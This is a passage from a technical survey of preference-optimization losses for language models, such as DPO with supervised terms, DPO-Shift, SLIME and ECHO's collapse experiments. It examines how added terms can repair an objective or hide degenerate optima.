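With one pair per prompt, the loss is lowest when the policy always gives the preferred response. The loss removes the common shift, but training to the minimum would mean memorizing the preferred responses.

### Adding a supervised loss

The most common remedy adds the SFT loss, also called the negative log-likelihood (NLL), on the preferred response. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used it to teach mathematical and scientific reasoning:

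$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

This term is outside the sigmoid. Since the DPO loss cannot go below zero, no amount of suppression can offset a low preferred probability.

The new term also gives the combined loss a specific minimum. The SFT loss is lowest when the policy reproduces the distribution of preferred responses in the data. If none of these responses is marked dispreferred elsewhere, that policy gives dispreferred responses zero probability, so the DPO loss is at its lowest too. It therefore minimizes the combined loss for every positive $\alpha$ and every $\beta$, whatever the reference model. A larger $\alpha$ strengthens the pull toward imitation without moving the minimum.

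One experiment in *Rethinking DPO* came close to this minimum. It trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. With $\alpha$ at 1, the probability of the preferred responses approached 100% and that of the dispreferred ones approached zero. The KL divergence from the reference model was large under plain DPO and DPO with the SFT loss, but stayed small under DPOP and Bounded DPO.

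The strength of the SFT loss's pull depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged over tokens. *Rethinking DPO* argues that with beta at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 1, the SFT loss pushes the preferred response up at least ten times as hard as the DPO loss does. This is correct for summed log-probabilities, but Pang and colleagues divide by length, so for a 200-token response the SFT weight is 0.005 per nat, compared with an initial DPO weight of 0.05. The SFT push exceeds the DPO push only after the margin passes about 29 nats. Two papers that both report $\alpha=1$ can therefore describe very different objectives.

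### How much of the gain is supervised learning

If the minimum is imitation, ordinary supervised learning may account for part of any improvement. Pang and colleagues report the comparisons needed to estimate that part. They started with the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, released in 2023, and sampled 20 or 30 solutions per problem. Each pair contained a solution that reached the correct final answer and one that did not. They tried four values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 2 and chose 1. The table shows test accuracy after one round.

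| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on preferred answers | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO plus SFT loss | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

SFT alone accounts for 9.6 of the 17.5 points gained on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 2.0 of the 7.0 on ARC-Challenge (science questions), and 4.3 of the 5.2 on MATH (competition problems). The remaining 0.9 points on MATH are only slightly more than the sampling error on 5,000 problems, so the combined loss added little beyond SFT on that test.

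The separate gains from SFT and DPO sum to 15.8, 7.0 and 4.2 points on the three tests, close to the combined loss's gains of 17.5, 7.0 and 5.2. But running the two stages one after the other worked much worse on both mathematics tests. On GSM8K, the preferred solutions lost probability during DPO, especially when the model had already learned them through SFT. The supervised term seems to help largely by preventing DPO from undoing what SFT teaches.

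SFT alone raised the probability of wrong solutions almost as much as that of correct ones, probably because the two share so much text. The DPO loss widened the gap between their probabilities.

Three more rounds, each with new pairs and the previous round's model as the reference, raised GSM8K accuracy to 81.6%. Doubling the first round's pairs gave only 74.8%, so the later gains did not come from extra data alone.

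Pang and colleagues note two limits of their experiments. Their models generated most of the training responses themselves, so it is unclear whether the SFT loss is necessary when the responses come from elsewhere. They also tested only tasks with a correct answer, where imitating the preferred response is more clearly desirable than in open-ended chat. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends combining DPO with the SFT loss for reasoning, with both losses weighted at 1, on the grounds that DPO can teach a model to recognize correct reasoning without teaching it to produce any.

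Results from smaller experiments on chat data are less clear. *Rethinking DPO* compares four losses on the instruction-following test IFEval and on GSM8K, using Qwen2.5 models of two sizes.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO plus SFT loss | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

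Each score comes from a single run, and IFEval has only 541 instructions, so most of these gaps are too small to rank the methods. These results don't show the large improvement on GSM8K that Pang and colleagues found with the SFT loss.

### Llama 3's two changes to DPO

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on models of up to 405 billion parameters, describes adding the same supervised term to DPO, with a weight of 0.2 and DPO's beta set to 0.1. The term was meant to keep the format of generated text intact and to stop preferred responses from losing log-probability. If Meta averaged the term over tokens, as Pang and colleagues did, its initial gradient with respect to a response's log-probability would be about one seventieth of DPO's for a response of 284 tokens, the average in Meta's preference data.

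The developers also left formatting tokens out of the DPO loss. These tokens mark who is speaking and where a message ends, so they occur in both the preferred and dispreferred responses. When the loss included them, models sometimes repeated text at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. The developers suspect that the loss was pushing the probability of the same tokens up and down at once. For example, DPO raises the probability of an end marker after the preferred response and lowers it after the dispreferred one, although the marker belongs at the end of both.

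Masking these tokens removes the conflict but does not address the common shift in the rest of the response. The developers describe both changes without ablation figures, and other parts of the recipe could also have reduced displacement. They discarded pairs with similar responses, used recent data from their best models and averaged the weights of models from different runs. Llama 3's success is therefore evidence for the whole combination rather than for a supervised weight of 0.2 by itself.

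### Fixing the sum of the two log-probabilities

DPO determines the difference between two log-probabilities, so fixing their sum is enough to determine both. Asadi and colleagues propose this as a constraint:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}=0$$

In the earlier example, the reference probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, so their product must stay at 0.0002. A margin of ln 10 requires the preferred response to be 20 times as likely as the other. Only one pair of probabilities satisfies both conditions:

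$$\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)=\sqrt{\frac{0.0002}{20}}\approx 0.0032,\qquad \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx 0.063$$

The constraint splits the margin evenly, raising the preferred response's probability by a factor of about 3.2 and lowering the other's by the same factor. This rules out policies A and B. The constraint also limits the margin, because the preferred response's probability cannot exceed 1. The limit here is about 7.8 nats. For a 100-token response with a log-probability of −69, it would be about 139 nats, which is too high to matter in most runs.

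In practice, Asadi and colleagues add the square of the sum to the loss, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. If the labels are soft, the loss has a finite target margin, and a policy can reach that margin while keeping the sum at zero. The minimum is then the same as under the hard constraint for any positive $\lambda$. With hard labels, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin widens, and the policy can exceed the limit of 7.8 nats, though it incurs a penalty. The margin at the minimum is still finite because the penalty grows with the square of the violation while the DPO loss flattens.

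The penalty's weight matters more during training. Asadi and colleagues set it to 0.0002. If both responses lose 10 nats, the penalty adds 0.08 to the loss and pulls each log-probability back with a weight of 0.008, compared with DPO's initial weight of 0.05 when beta is 0.1. The pull reaches 0.05 only when each response has lost about 62 nats, so using a penalty of this kind doesn't rule out substantial displacement.

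An alternative version fixes the sum of the two probabilities themselves, which N-DPO controls using per-token averages. The preferred response can then gain at most what the dispreferred one loses, so in the example it can rise from 0.02 to at most 0.03. The version based on log-probabilities did better in comparisons on UltraFeedback with a judge model. With Zephyr-7B, it also scored above DPO and DPOP on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions graded by a language model. Asadi and colleagues did not tune the weight separately for each version.

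### DPO-Shift trades margin for probability

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the dispreferred response's part of the margin by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r_w-f\,r_l\big)$$

The form is the same as in gated DPO, except that $f$ does not depend on how unlikely the dispreferred response has become. Yang and colleagues prove that, compared with a DPO step, a small step on this loss changes the preferred log-probability by an amount proportional to

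$$(1-f)\,\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The change in a smoothed measure of how often the policy orders pairs correctly is proportional to

$$(1-f)\,\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

On UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B, the first expression was positive for 71% of test pairs and the second was negative for 82%. A smaller $f$ therefore usually keeps the preferred response's probability higher and slows the growth of the margin. In the gradient entanglement example, setting $f$ to 0.95 makes the preferred response fall by 0.52 units instead of 0.6, and the margin grow by 1.68 instead of 1.8. With $f$ at 0.5, the preferred response rises by 0.2, but the margin grows by only 0.6.

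When Yang and colleagues set $f$ to 1.05, Llama-3-8B soon wrote unreadable text. The formula explains why a value just above 1 could be so harmful. If both log-probabilities fall by one nat, the scaled margin changes by $\beta(f-1)$. This shared fall increases the loss when $f$ is below 1 but reduces it when $f$ is above 1, so training with $f$ above 1 can lower the loss indefinitely by making both responses less likely. Plain DPO sets $f$ to exactly 1, where a shared fall leaves the loss unchanged.

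The table compares these losses on policies A and B, treating each response as a single token and setting beta to 1. The last column gives the lowest loss a policy can approach if the preferred response's probability stays at 0.001, as in B.

| Loss | Policy A | Policy B | Lowest loss at B's preferred probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ at 0.95 | 0.092 | 0.123 | 0 |
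| DPOP, weight 5 | 0.095 | 12.7 | 0 |
| DPO with Asadi and colleagues' penalty | 0.098 | 0.109 | 0.03 |
| DPO plus SFT loss, weight 0.2 | 0.28 | 1.48 | 1.38 |
| Bounded DPO, half reference | 0.07 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

DPOP assigns policy B by far the highest loss, but lowering the rejected response's probability further can drive that loss to zero. A large penalty at one policy is therefore weak evidence of where the minimum is.

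### SLIME protects both responses

*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) drops the reference model and combines three terms. The first is an SFT loss on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.1. The second penalizes very low token probabilities in the dispreferred response. The third widens the gap between the two responses' average per-token log-probabilities and becomes zero once the gap reaches 1.5 nats.

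The second term reverses the usual treatment of dispreferred responses. Afanasyev and Iov argue that these often contain correct grammar and partly valid reasoning, so suppressing every token damages the model's fluency. For a token with log-probability $\ell_t$, the penalty is

$$0.1\,\big[\log\big(1+e^{-\ell_t-1.25}\big)\big]^{2.5}$$

It is 0.04 at a token probability of 29% and about 2.1 at 1%, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. An infinite margin is therefore no longer optimal, and the SFT term stops the probabilities of both responses from falling together. But the target of 1.5 nats per token is large, amounting to 300 nats for two responses of 200 tokens, compared with 22 for conservative DPO with typical settings. Without a reference model, nothing in the loss keeps the policy near its starting point.

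Afanasyev and Iov trained three base models on UltraFeedback with gradient clipping turned off. All three had first gone through SFT on a separate third of the data.

| Model | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, SLIME | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 4.92 | 5.49 | 11.1 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.30 | 5.93 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 5.15 | 6.15 | 11.8 | 13.1 |

SLIME was ahead on MT-Bench throughout. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, DPO was ahead with Llama. The other two differences were within the reported error ranges.

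In the ablations on Gemma, only the SFT term clearly mattered. Removing it lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, close to DPO's 5.15. Removing any other single component lowered the score by 0.25 to 0.41. Those smaller drops may be noise, since changing the penalty's exponent from 2.5 to 2 or 3 lowered it about as much, by 0.39 and 0.49 respectively.

### Supervised learning as an inner problem

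Jian and colleagues make the supervised goal part of a bilevel problem, in which one optimization is a condition of another. The outer problem minimizes the DPO loss over a small set of added weights, called adapters. The inner problem requires the model's original weights to minimize the SFT loss, given those adapters.

Solving the inner problem exactly at every step would be too slow. Their algorithm instead copies the original weights, trains the copy for a few SFT steps and uses its loss as an estimate of the best achievable value, $\mathcal{L}^*_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. It then minimizes

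$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}-\mathcal{L}^*_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)+\gamma\max\big(0,\;\|g_l\|-\|g_w\|\big)$$

The middle term has the same gradient with respect to the original weights as an ordinary SFT loss, because the subtracted value depends only on the adapters. If the original weights can compensate for any adapter, the model at the minimum again imitates the supervised data.

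The last term acts when the dispreferred response has the longer gradient. Jian and colleagues say it guards against the dispreferred response becoming more likely, but by their own bounds it instead protects the preferred response, which can lose probability only when the dispreferred response's gradient is longer.

On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 44.3% after SFT, 35.4% after SFT and DPO, and 49.3% with the bilevel method. The corresponding scores for Llama-3.2-1B were 50.5%, 49.6% and 54.4%. Since the bilevel method continues supervised training throughout the preference stage, the comparison with plain DPO does not show how much of the gain comes from the bilevel structure and how much from the extra supervised training.

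Another of their experiments shows why making preferred responses more likely is not enough. They asked the Qwen model for 11 × 12 and built pairs from five correct and five incorrect answers. They left out the model's most likely answer, which was not among the preferred ones. DPO raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the incorrect ones, as intended, but it also made the omitted answer more likely, which they would have missed by tracking only the responses in the data.

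### When the preferred response should become less likely

Using any of these terms assumes that the preferred response should be at least as probable as it was at the start, but the label only records that it was preferred to one other response. By the optimal-policy formula, the original objective raises a response's probability only if its reward is above $\beta\log Z(x)$, a kind of average reward over the reference model's possible responses, weighted toward the best ones. A preferred response with a reward below this threshold should become less likely. Its reward can easily be that low when a weaker model wrote both responses, and an SFT term then trains the policy to imitate text worse than its own.

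The DPO-Shift experiments support this objection. The smallest $f$ raised the preferred responses' probability most but gave poor MT-Bench scores.

| Setting | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| $f$ at 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| $f$ at 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| $f$ at 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |

Yang and colleagues also report perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to a text. On held-out preferred responses, it was 4.5 with $f$ at 0.95 and 19.0 with DPO, yet that setting did not beat DPO on MT-Bench with either model. DPO-Shift won direct comparisons with DPO when $f$ was close to 1, but the judge was shown an answer from the dataset and told to consider how close each response came to it, which favors a model that imitates the data.

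Asadi and colleagues want their method to avoid a collapse of both probabilities, but they too found that raising the preferred response's probability does not always give the best model. In their experience, the best results usually involve making some responses outside the data more likely. Shi and colleagues' finding that quality usually peaked at a moderate likelihood is consistent with this.

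The objection is weakest where the preferred response is a good target, such as a solution with a verified answer or a refusal that the developer wants to preserve. For everyday chat, a penalty that applies only when the preferred response's probability falls below its reference value, as in DPOP, depends less on that response being good than a term that always pushes its probability up. Even that penalty will sometimes resist a decrease that would improve the original objective, and we can't tell from a single preference pair when this happens.

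## Telling a repaired objective from a hidden failure

A fix repairs an objective when the designer would accept every policy that minimizes the new loss. It hides a failure when the reported measurements look good but training can still reach a degenerate optimum. Models trained under the two kinds of fix could be equally good at release. The difference appears when someone trains longer, raises the learning rate or changes the optimizer.

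"Reach" here means that a run with the same loss gets close enough to a degenerate optimum to damage the model's text.

### The argument and the evidence it needs

1. The plain loss has degenerate optima.
2. The fix leaves them within reach.
3. The reported measurements cannot show whether training is approaching one.
4. A good report is therefore not evidence of a sound objective.

Premise 1 needs a derivation. Fisch and colleagues provide one for plain DPO with one label per pair by proving that every minimizer has an infinite margin.

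Premise 2 needs a derivation showing that bad policies still minimize the modified loss, and an experiment showing a run heading toward one. The derivation alone would leave open the possibility that no realistic run reaches such a policy, while a collapse observed without the derivation might only be a sign of unstable optimization.

Premise 3 requires two policies that the measurements cannot distinguish. Policies A and B from the earlier example have the same DPO loss and the same margin. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem in a real training run. Early in DPO training, Pythia-2.8B's ranking accuracy (the share of pairs it ordered correctly) rose along with its win rate, with GPT-4 judging 500 responses. Later, its win rate fell while its ranking accuracy and its loss on held-out pairs kept improving.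 One reason, according to *Preference learning made easy* (2025), is that ranking accuracy ignores how likely the model is to write either response in a pair.

A report of good results leaves open whether the fix repaired the objective or hid a failure, but it doesn't follow that the objective is unsound. Independent judgments of sampled text can show that a particular checkpoint is good, but that checkpoint may come from early in a run that would later have collapsed.

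### Near-perfect ranking and one repeated token

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, provide the most detailed test of premises 2 and 3. Their main dataset has 5,383 lists of four responses to driving situations, ranked by the severity of their physical consequences. The loss trains the model to pick the best response in a list, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two:

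$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\log\frac{e^{\beta s_k}}{\sum_{j\ge k}e^{\beta s_j}}$$

$s_k$ is the average log-probability per token of the $k$-th best response. The loss uses no reference model, and $\beta$ is between 0.12 and 0.40. With only two responses, the loss is SimPO without $\gamma$. Adding the same amount to all four scores leaves the loss unchanged, so this loss, like DPO's, does not constrain a common shift in the scores.

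After 504 steps, or three passes over the data, Llama-2-7B ranked the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But 96% of its sampled responses were degenerate, and nearly all of those repeated the fragment "textt".

Li and colleagues compared the original and trained models' next-token probabilities at each position in existing rejected responses to see where the probability had gone. One token, "textt", received 89% of the "released" probability, their term for the probability that training took away from tokens.

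When the training was repeated on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 14 collapsed. Six collapsed within the original training budget, and the other eight only in runs three or six times as long. Of the three that did not collapse, only Llama-3.2-3B was trained for six times the original budget.

This count depends on the definition of collapse. A run counted as collapsed if one token took most of the released probability or if most samples were degenerate. Three of the 14 (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and OLMo-2-7B) met only the first condition, with at most 22% of samples flagged for repetition or for cycling through forms of one word. Those checks miss some kinds of bad text, so more of these three models' samples may have been degenerate.

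### A shift shared by preferred and rejected responses

The cause lies in the final hidden state, the vector $h$ that the model turns into next-token scores. Li and colleagues measured how far training had moved this vector at each position $t$ and split the movement in two:

$$h_t-h_t^{\text{base}}=\bar b+r_t$$

The shared part, $\bar b$, is the average movement over positions and responses, and $r_t$ is the remainder at position $t$. The shared part was nearly the same for every prompt and pointed in almost the same direction for preferred and rejected responses (cosine between 0.83 and 0.996).

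Suppose a useless token starts with probability $e^{-20}$, and the shared shift raises its logit by 50 while leaving the others alone. The token then takes nearly all the probability, and the log-probability of every other token falls by about 30 nats. This happens in both preferred and rejected responses, so their per-token averages all fall by the same amount and the loss doesn't change.

The measurements fit this explanation. In four collapsing runs, adding only $\bar b$ to the original model's hidden states lowered the scores of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the difference between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats in an average list.

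Four interventions tested whether the shift causes the collapse:

- Adding $\bar b$ alone to the original model's hidden states made the collapse token the most likely one at nearly every position of the rejected responses. Adding $r_t$ alone rarely did.
- Subtracting $\bar b$ before computing the rejected responses' part of the loss, so that training gained nothing from the shift there, prevented the collapse in the main experiment.
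- Adding $\bar b$ while the original model generated text caused the same collapse on every held-out prompt. Random vectors of the same length did not.
- Subtracting half of the shift's effect on the logits of the collapsed model reduced degenerate samples from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

This is strong evidence, because the shift is both sufficient to produce the collapse and necessary to sustain it. Li and colleagues also used two earlier runs that updated all the weights to predict, in writing, that a third such run would collapse between steps 200 and 300. It collapsed at step 250.

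A shared shift is not harmful in itself. Supervised training alone produced a shift of substantial length, but it raised no token's logit by more than 3.4. A shift causes a collapse only if it raises one token's logit by more than the gap between that token and the original model's top token. On UltraFeedback, this gap was typically 17.5 nats for the collapse token.

This differs from squeezing, in which lost probability collects on outputs that are already likely, as *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also describes. Here the probability moved to collapse tokens, which typically started 17 to 39 nats below the models' preferred tokens.

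### How far each loss keeps pushing

Li and colleagues explain the differences between losses by the margin at which each loss's gradient becomes negligible. At a scaled margin of 5, the gradient weight has fallen to about 1% of its starting value. This margin corresponds to $5/\beta$ nats per token for a loss that averages log-probabilities, and to $5/(\beta n)$ for one that sums them over a response of $n$ tokens. SimPO's $\gamma$ raises the first figure by $\gamma/\beta$.

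The experiment compared the losses on pairs from UltraFeedback, where responses average 182 tokens. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B after the base budget and after three times that budget. A response wins if the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scores it higher than the original model's sample.

| Loss | Stops pushing at (nats per token) | Degenerate samples, base / triple | Wins, base / triple |
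|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, beta 0.12 | 42 | 99% / not run | 25% / not run |
| The same with a reference model | 42 | 99% / 99% | 26% / 17% |
| SimPO, adapters | 2.4 | 0.7% / 28% | 7% / 6% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 2.4 | 0.7% / 80% | 10% / 7% |
| Textbook DPO, beta 0.1 | 0.3 | 3% / 1% | 68% / 66% |

Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent the collapse. This result is expected from the algebra, because a frozen reference model contributes only a fixed number per pair.

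Textbook DPO did not collapse, which is the most important limit on what *ECHO* shows about ordinary practice. Li and colleagues attribute this stability to DPO's low stopping point. If they are right, textbook DPO is stable because its gradient fades early, and its objective still has degenerate optima.

But the stopping point cannot be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also ran textbook DPO with beta as low as 0.0003, which by their formula moves the stopping point to about 92 nats per token. Yet the shift grew strong enough to override the original model's top token only in runs that averaged over tokens. This may be partly because very small values of beta also shrink the updates.

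Response length may be another. If a shift lowers every token's log-probability by 30 nats, the sum falls by 3,000 for a 100-token response and by 6,000 for a 200-token response. The difference between the two averages stays the same, but the difference between the sums changes, so the loss rises sharply on pairs where the preferred response is longer.

The case closest to real use started from the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B checkpoint released by SimPO's developers and used their settings. No single token took over, even at triple the budget. That increase raised the share of held-out pairs ordered correctly from 67% to 75% but lowered the win rate against the starting model from 63% to 34%, so choosing by ranking accuracy alone would have favored the worse model.

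### Better ranking, worse text

Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, Li and colleagues found that the reward model tended to prefer text less often when it came from runs that ranked held-out pairs more accurately. The rank correlation between accuracy and preference was −0.78, and −0.79 with a second reward model, ArmoRM.

The correlation makes the relationship look steadier than it is, because the runs form two groups. Six runs, which used textbook DPO or included a substantial supervised term, won 52% to 68% of comparisons and ordered 63% to 66% of pairs correctly. The other 11 won 6% to 26% and ordered 67% to 76% correctly. Most of the correlation comes from the gap between the groups. Within the group of 11, the correlation calculated from rounded figures is only about −0.3, which is weak evidence with so few runs.

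The result still supports premise 3, which requires only that a method can rank responses well and still generate bad text. It doesn't show that improving a given method's ranking accuracy makes its text worse.

The low-scoring group also includes two runs in which Li and colleagues controlled the shared shift but used no supervised term. These runs won only 20% and 17% of comparisons. Controlling the shift can therefore prevent one kind of collapse without producing good responses.

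### Is the supervised term hiding a failure?

Li and colleagues added three familiar fixes to the listwise loss, one at a time, using triple the budget on the driving data. They compared these with their own method, which combines the supervised term with two ways of countering the shared shift. The first keeps the shift out of the rejected side of the loss, and the second penalizes the shift's effect on the logits.

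| Fix, Llama-2-7B | Released probability on one token | Degenerate samples | Held-out pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised term only | 71% | 2% | 97% |
| N-DPO | 78% | 18% | 96% |
| DPO-Positive | 81% | 24% | 96% |
| Supervised term and shift control | 20% | 6–12% | 95% |

Reading a sample of the model's text could have exposed the failure with DPO-Positive and N-DPO, but ranking accuracy did not. N-DPO beat DPO on benchmarks in Im and colleagues' own experiments, but this test was hard because, with beta at 0.12 to 0.40, the loss kept pushing to between 12 and 42 nats per token, compared with 2.4 for SimPO.

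The supervised term is the difficult case. It produced the cleanest samples in the table, cleaner even than those from the recipe that controlled the shift, but 71% of the released probability went to a single rare token.

This is arguably harmless, because the bad distribution doesn't affect users if it appears only in contexts that never arise. Li and colleagues measured the released probability along rejected responses, which the trained model would almost never write. Their measurement is also a share of the released probability, so it doesn't give the token's total probability. On UltraFeedback at the base budget, the run with only a supervised term won 64% of comparisons, about the same as textbook DPO and the full recipe.

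But some of those contexts can arise. Li and colleagues report that when a supervised term prevents immediate collapse, the collapse token moves to positions after the desired answer, where the term has no effect. A sampler that stops at the usual length never reaches those positions. With OLMo-3-7B at six times the base budget, the token's share of released probability passed 80% despite the supervised term.

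A policy that minimizes the combined loss can produce clean samples and still have a bad distribution. It imitates the preferred responses and never begins a rejected one. But a language model also assigns next-token probabilities in contexts it would never produce, such as partway through a rejected response. There, the loss depends only on how unlikely the remaining rejected tokens are, so putting all the probability on "textt" lowers it as much as a sensible correction would.

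The supervised term repairs the distribution of responses to the training prompts, but not how the model continues a rejected response that is already partly written. This hardly matters for a model that always writes its own answer to a familiar kind of prompt. It is a hidden failure if users can supply the beginning of a response, or if an agent has to continue from its own earlier mistake. Starting generation partway through a rejected response and judging the continuation tests for this directly.

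*ECHO* ran most settings once, with two extra seeds for the main ones. Its models have at most 14 billion parameters, and except in the experiments with SimPO's checkpoint, it compared losses starting from base models without a separate SFT stage. The most dramatic collapses come from a loss that averages over tokens, with beta at about one twentieth of SimPO's usual value. *ECHO* therefore shows that masking happens, but not how common it is among released models.

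### Tests for masking

Only a derivation can support the claim that a fix has repaired the objective. The experimental tests can refute that claim or show that a particular model is good.

One derives the new minimum by writing out the modified loss and finding the policies that minimize it. If these still include the line of solutions that Asadi and colleagues derived for DPO-style losses, the fix has not repaired the objective, even if the model is good.

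*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) uses the analysis to build a repair. It traces the undetermined probabilities to an oversimplified regularizer and proves that the full version determines them, provided that an optimum exists and that the regularizer gives weight to every possible response. Computing the full version would require a sum over all those responses, so the method trains on an approximation. The proof covers only the exact loss, so a developer still has to check the approximate one. A proof of this kind also doesn't describe the path that training takes.

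Training past the usual budget can distinguish a fix that delays collapse from one that prevents it over the range tested. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) gives a reinforcement learning example in which training without a regularizer collapsed at about step 200. A regularizer with weight 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and one with weight 0.2 kept training stable past step 500. If the runs had ended at step 190, the weaker regularizer might have looked as good as the stronger one.

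*ECHO*'s own recipe kept working at up to three times the base budget in the four models tested. But at six times the budget on OLMo-2-7B, each added penalty only shifted where the lost probability went, first to related tokens, then to punctuation and early endings, and finally to groups of related words.

Extra training is a weaker test of a loss whose gradient fades. Under the earlier formula for one pair and plain gradient descent, tripling the training time at a beta of 0.1 adds only about 11 nats to an already wide margin. Textbook DPO's survival at triple the budget is therefore weak evidence that it would survive longer runs or higher learning rates. Raising the learning rate tests such a loss harder, though it can also cause instability unrelated to the minimum.

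Removing the fix shows whether a run depends on it. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) trains models to use software tools and removes its stabilizing components one at a time. Without the supervised warm-up before preference training, accuracy fell to 0% for both models tested, because their outputs no longer had the required format. When the supervised term was removed from preference training, accuracy was 14 to 18 points lower than with the full recipe.

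The size of the drop after removing a fix doesn't show which fix repaired the objective. The warm-up adds no term to the preference loss, so it mainly affects where training starts, yet removing it caused the largest drop. If removing a fix makes no difference, that run didn't need it, but a longer run might.

Without this test, the cause of a failure can remain unknown. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* combined length-normalized DPO with a supervised term, and the preferred responses kept nearly the same probability throughout. At least 96% of the margin came from making the rejected responses less likely. Average accuracy over eight seeds fell from 93.8% to 63.6% on sorting queries into five categories, a task outside the preference data. It fell by only 0.55 points on another such task, extracting three fields from a document. The study had no run without the supervised term, so its results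 can't show whether the term limited the damage, contributed to it or had no effect.

Absolute log-probabilities reveal a common shift that the margin hides, but their direction alone is a poor warning. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if the reference model already imitates the preferred responses, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right]\approx-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

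A KL divergence cannot be negative, so the average log-probability of preferred responses falls whenever the policy moves away from the reference model, whether the policy gets better or worse. A rise does not rule out failure either. In *ECHO*, the log-probability of Gemma-2-9B's preferred responses rose by 0.62 nats per token, while 11 of the model's 12 saved samples cycled through forms of the word "crash".

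Where the lost probability goes is more informative. Razin and colleagues listed the tokens that gained the most probability, which separated harmless rewording from reversals of meaning. Shi and colleagues tracked the ten most likely tokens under the trained policy. Li and colleagues tracked the original model's ten most likely tokens. The share of probability that stayed on those tokens correlated with Skywork's judgments at 0.74 and with ArmoRM's at 0.87.

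The shared shift can also give advance warning of collapse. In seven of nine models, the eventual collapse token was among the eight tokens the shift raised most before the collapse, in one case 1,200 steps earlier. Li and colleagues found this by examining completed runs, so nobody has yet shown that it can predict collapse during training. These measurements also depend on the text used. A bad distribution along rejected responses may never affect users, and a model whose distribution looks good along preferred responses can still collapse after the answer ends.

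Judging sampled text independently comes closest to measuring what users care about. Counting repetitions is not enough. By that measure, only 0.7% of SimPO's samples at the base budget were degenerate, but many of its responses were strings of unrelated words, and it won only 7% of comparisons.

Automated scoring can also make correct answers look like failures. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, average accuracy on the extraction task partway through training was 62% with exact string matching, but 99% when the scorer treated "1" and "Item 1" as the same answer. Judges can also disagree. One *ECHO* run won 24% of comparisons when Skywork was the judge and 45% when ArmoRM was. Even a reliable judge assesses only one checkpoint, on the prompts and response lengths sampled.

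## What comparisons between methods show when fixes go unreported

A paper that proposes a new preference loss usually shows that a model trained with it scores higher than one trained with DPO. For the higher score to show that the new objective is better, both runs must have used the same stabilizing fixes, had the same training budget and received equally careful tuning. Longer answers or a different style must also not be able to inflate the score. If a paper leaves any of this out, a fix may have produced the difference.

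### A precedent in reinforcement learning

Schulman and colleagues designed PPO as a simpler successor to Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between successive policies. Researchers credited PPO's higher scores to its ratio clip. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) identified nine other changes in PPO's standard code that the PPO paper barely mentioned or omitted. These included rescaling the rewards, lowering the learning rate during training and clipping the gradient at a norm of 0.5.

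"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" examined nine changes found in PPO code that aren't part of the core algorithm. It tested four of them in every combination on two simulated walking tasks, using the best learning rate for each combination. Three of the four strongly affected the reward. The paper also trained TRPO with such changes and PPO without them. The final reward depended more on these changes than on the choice between PPO and TRPO.

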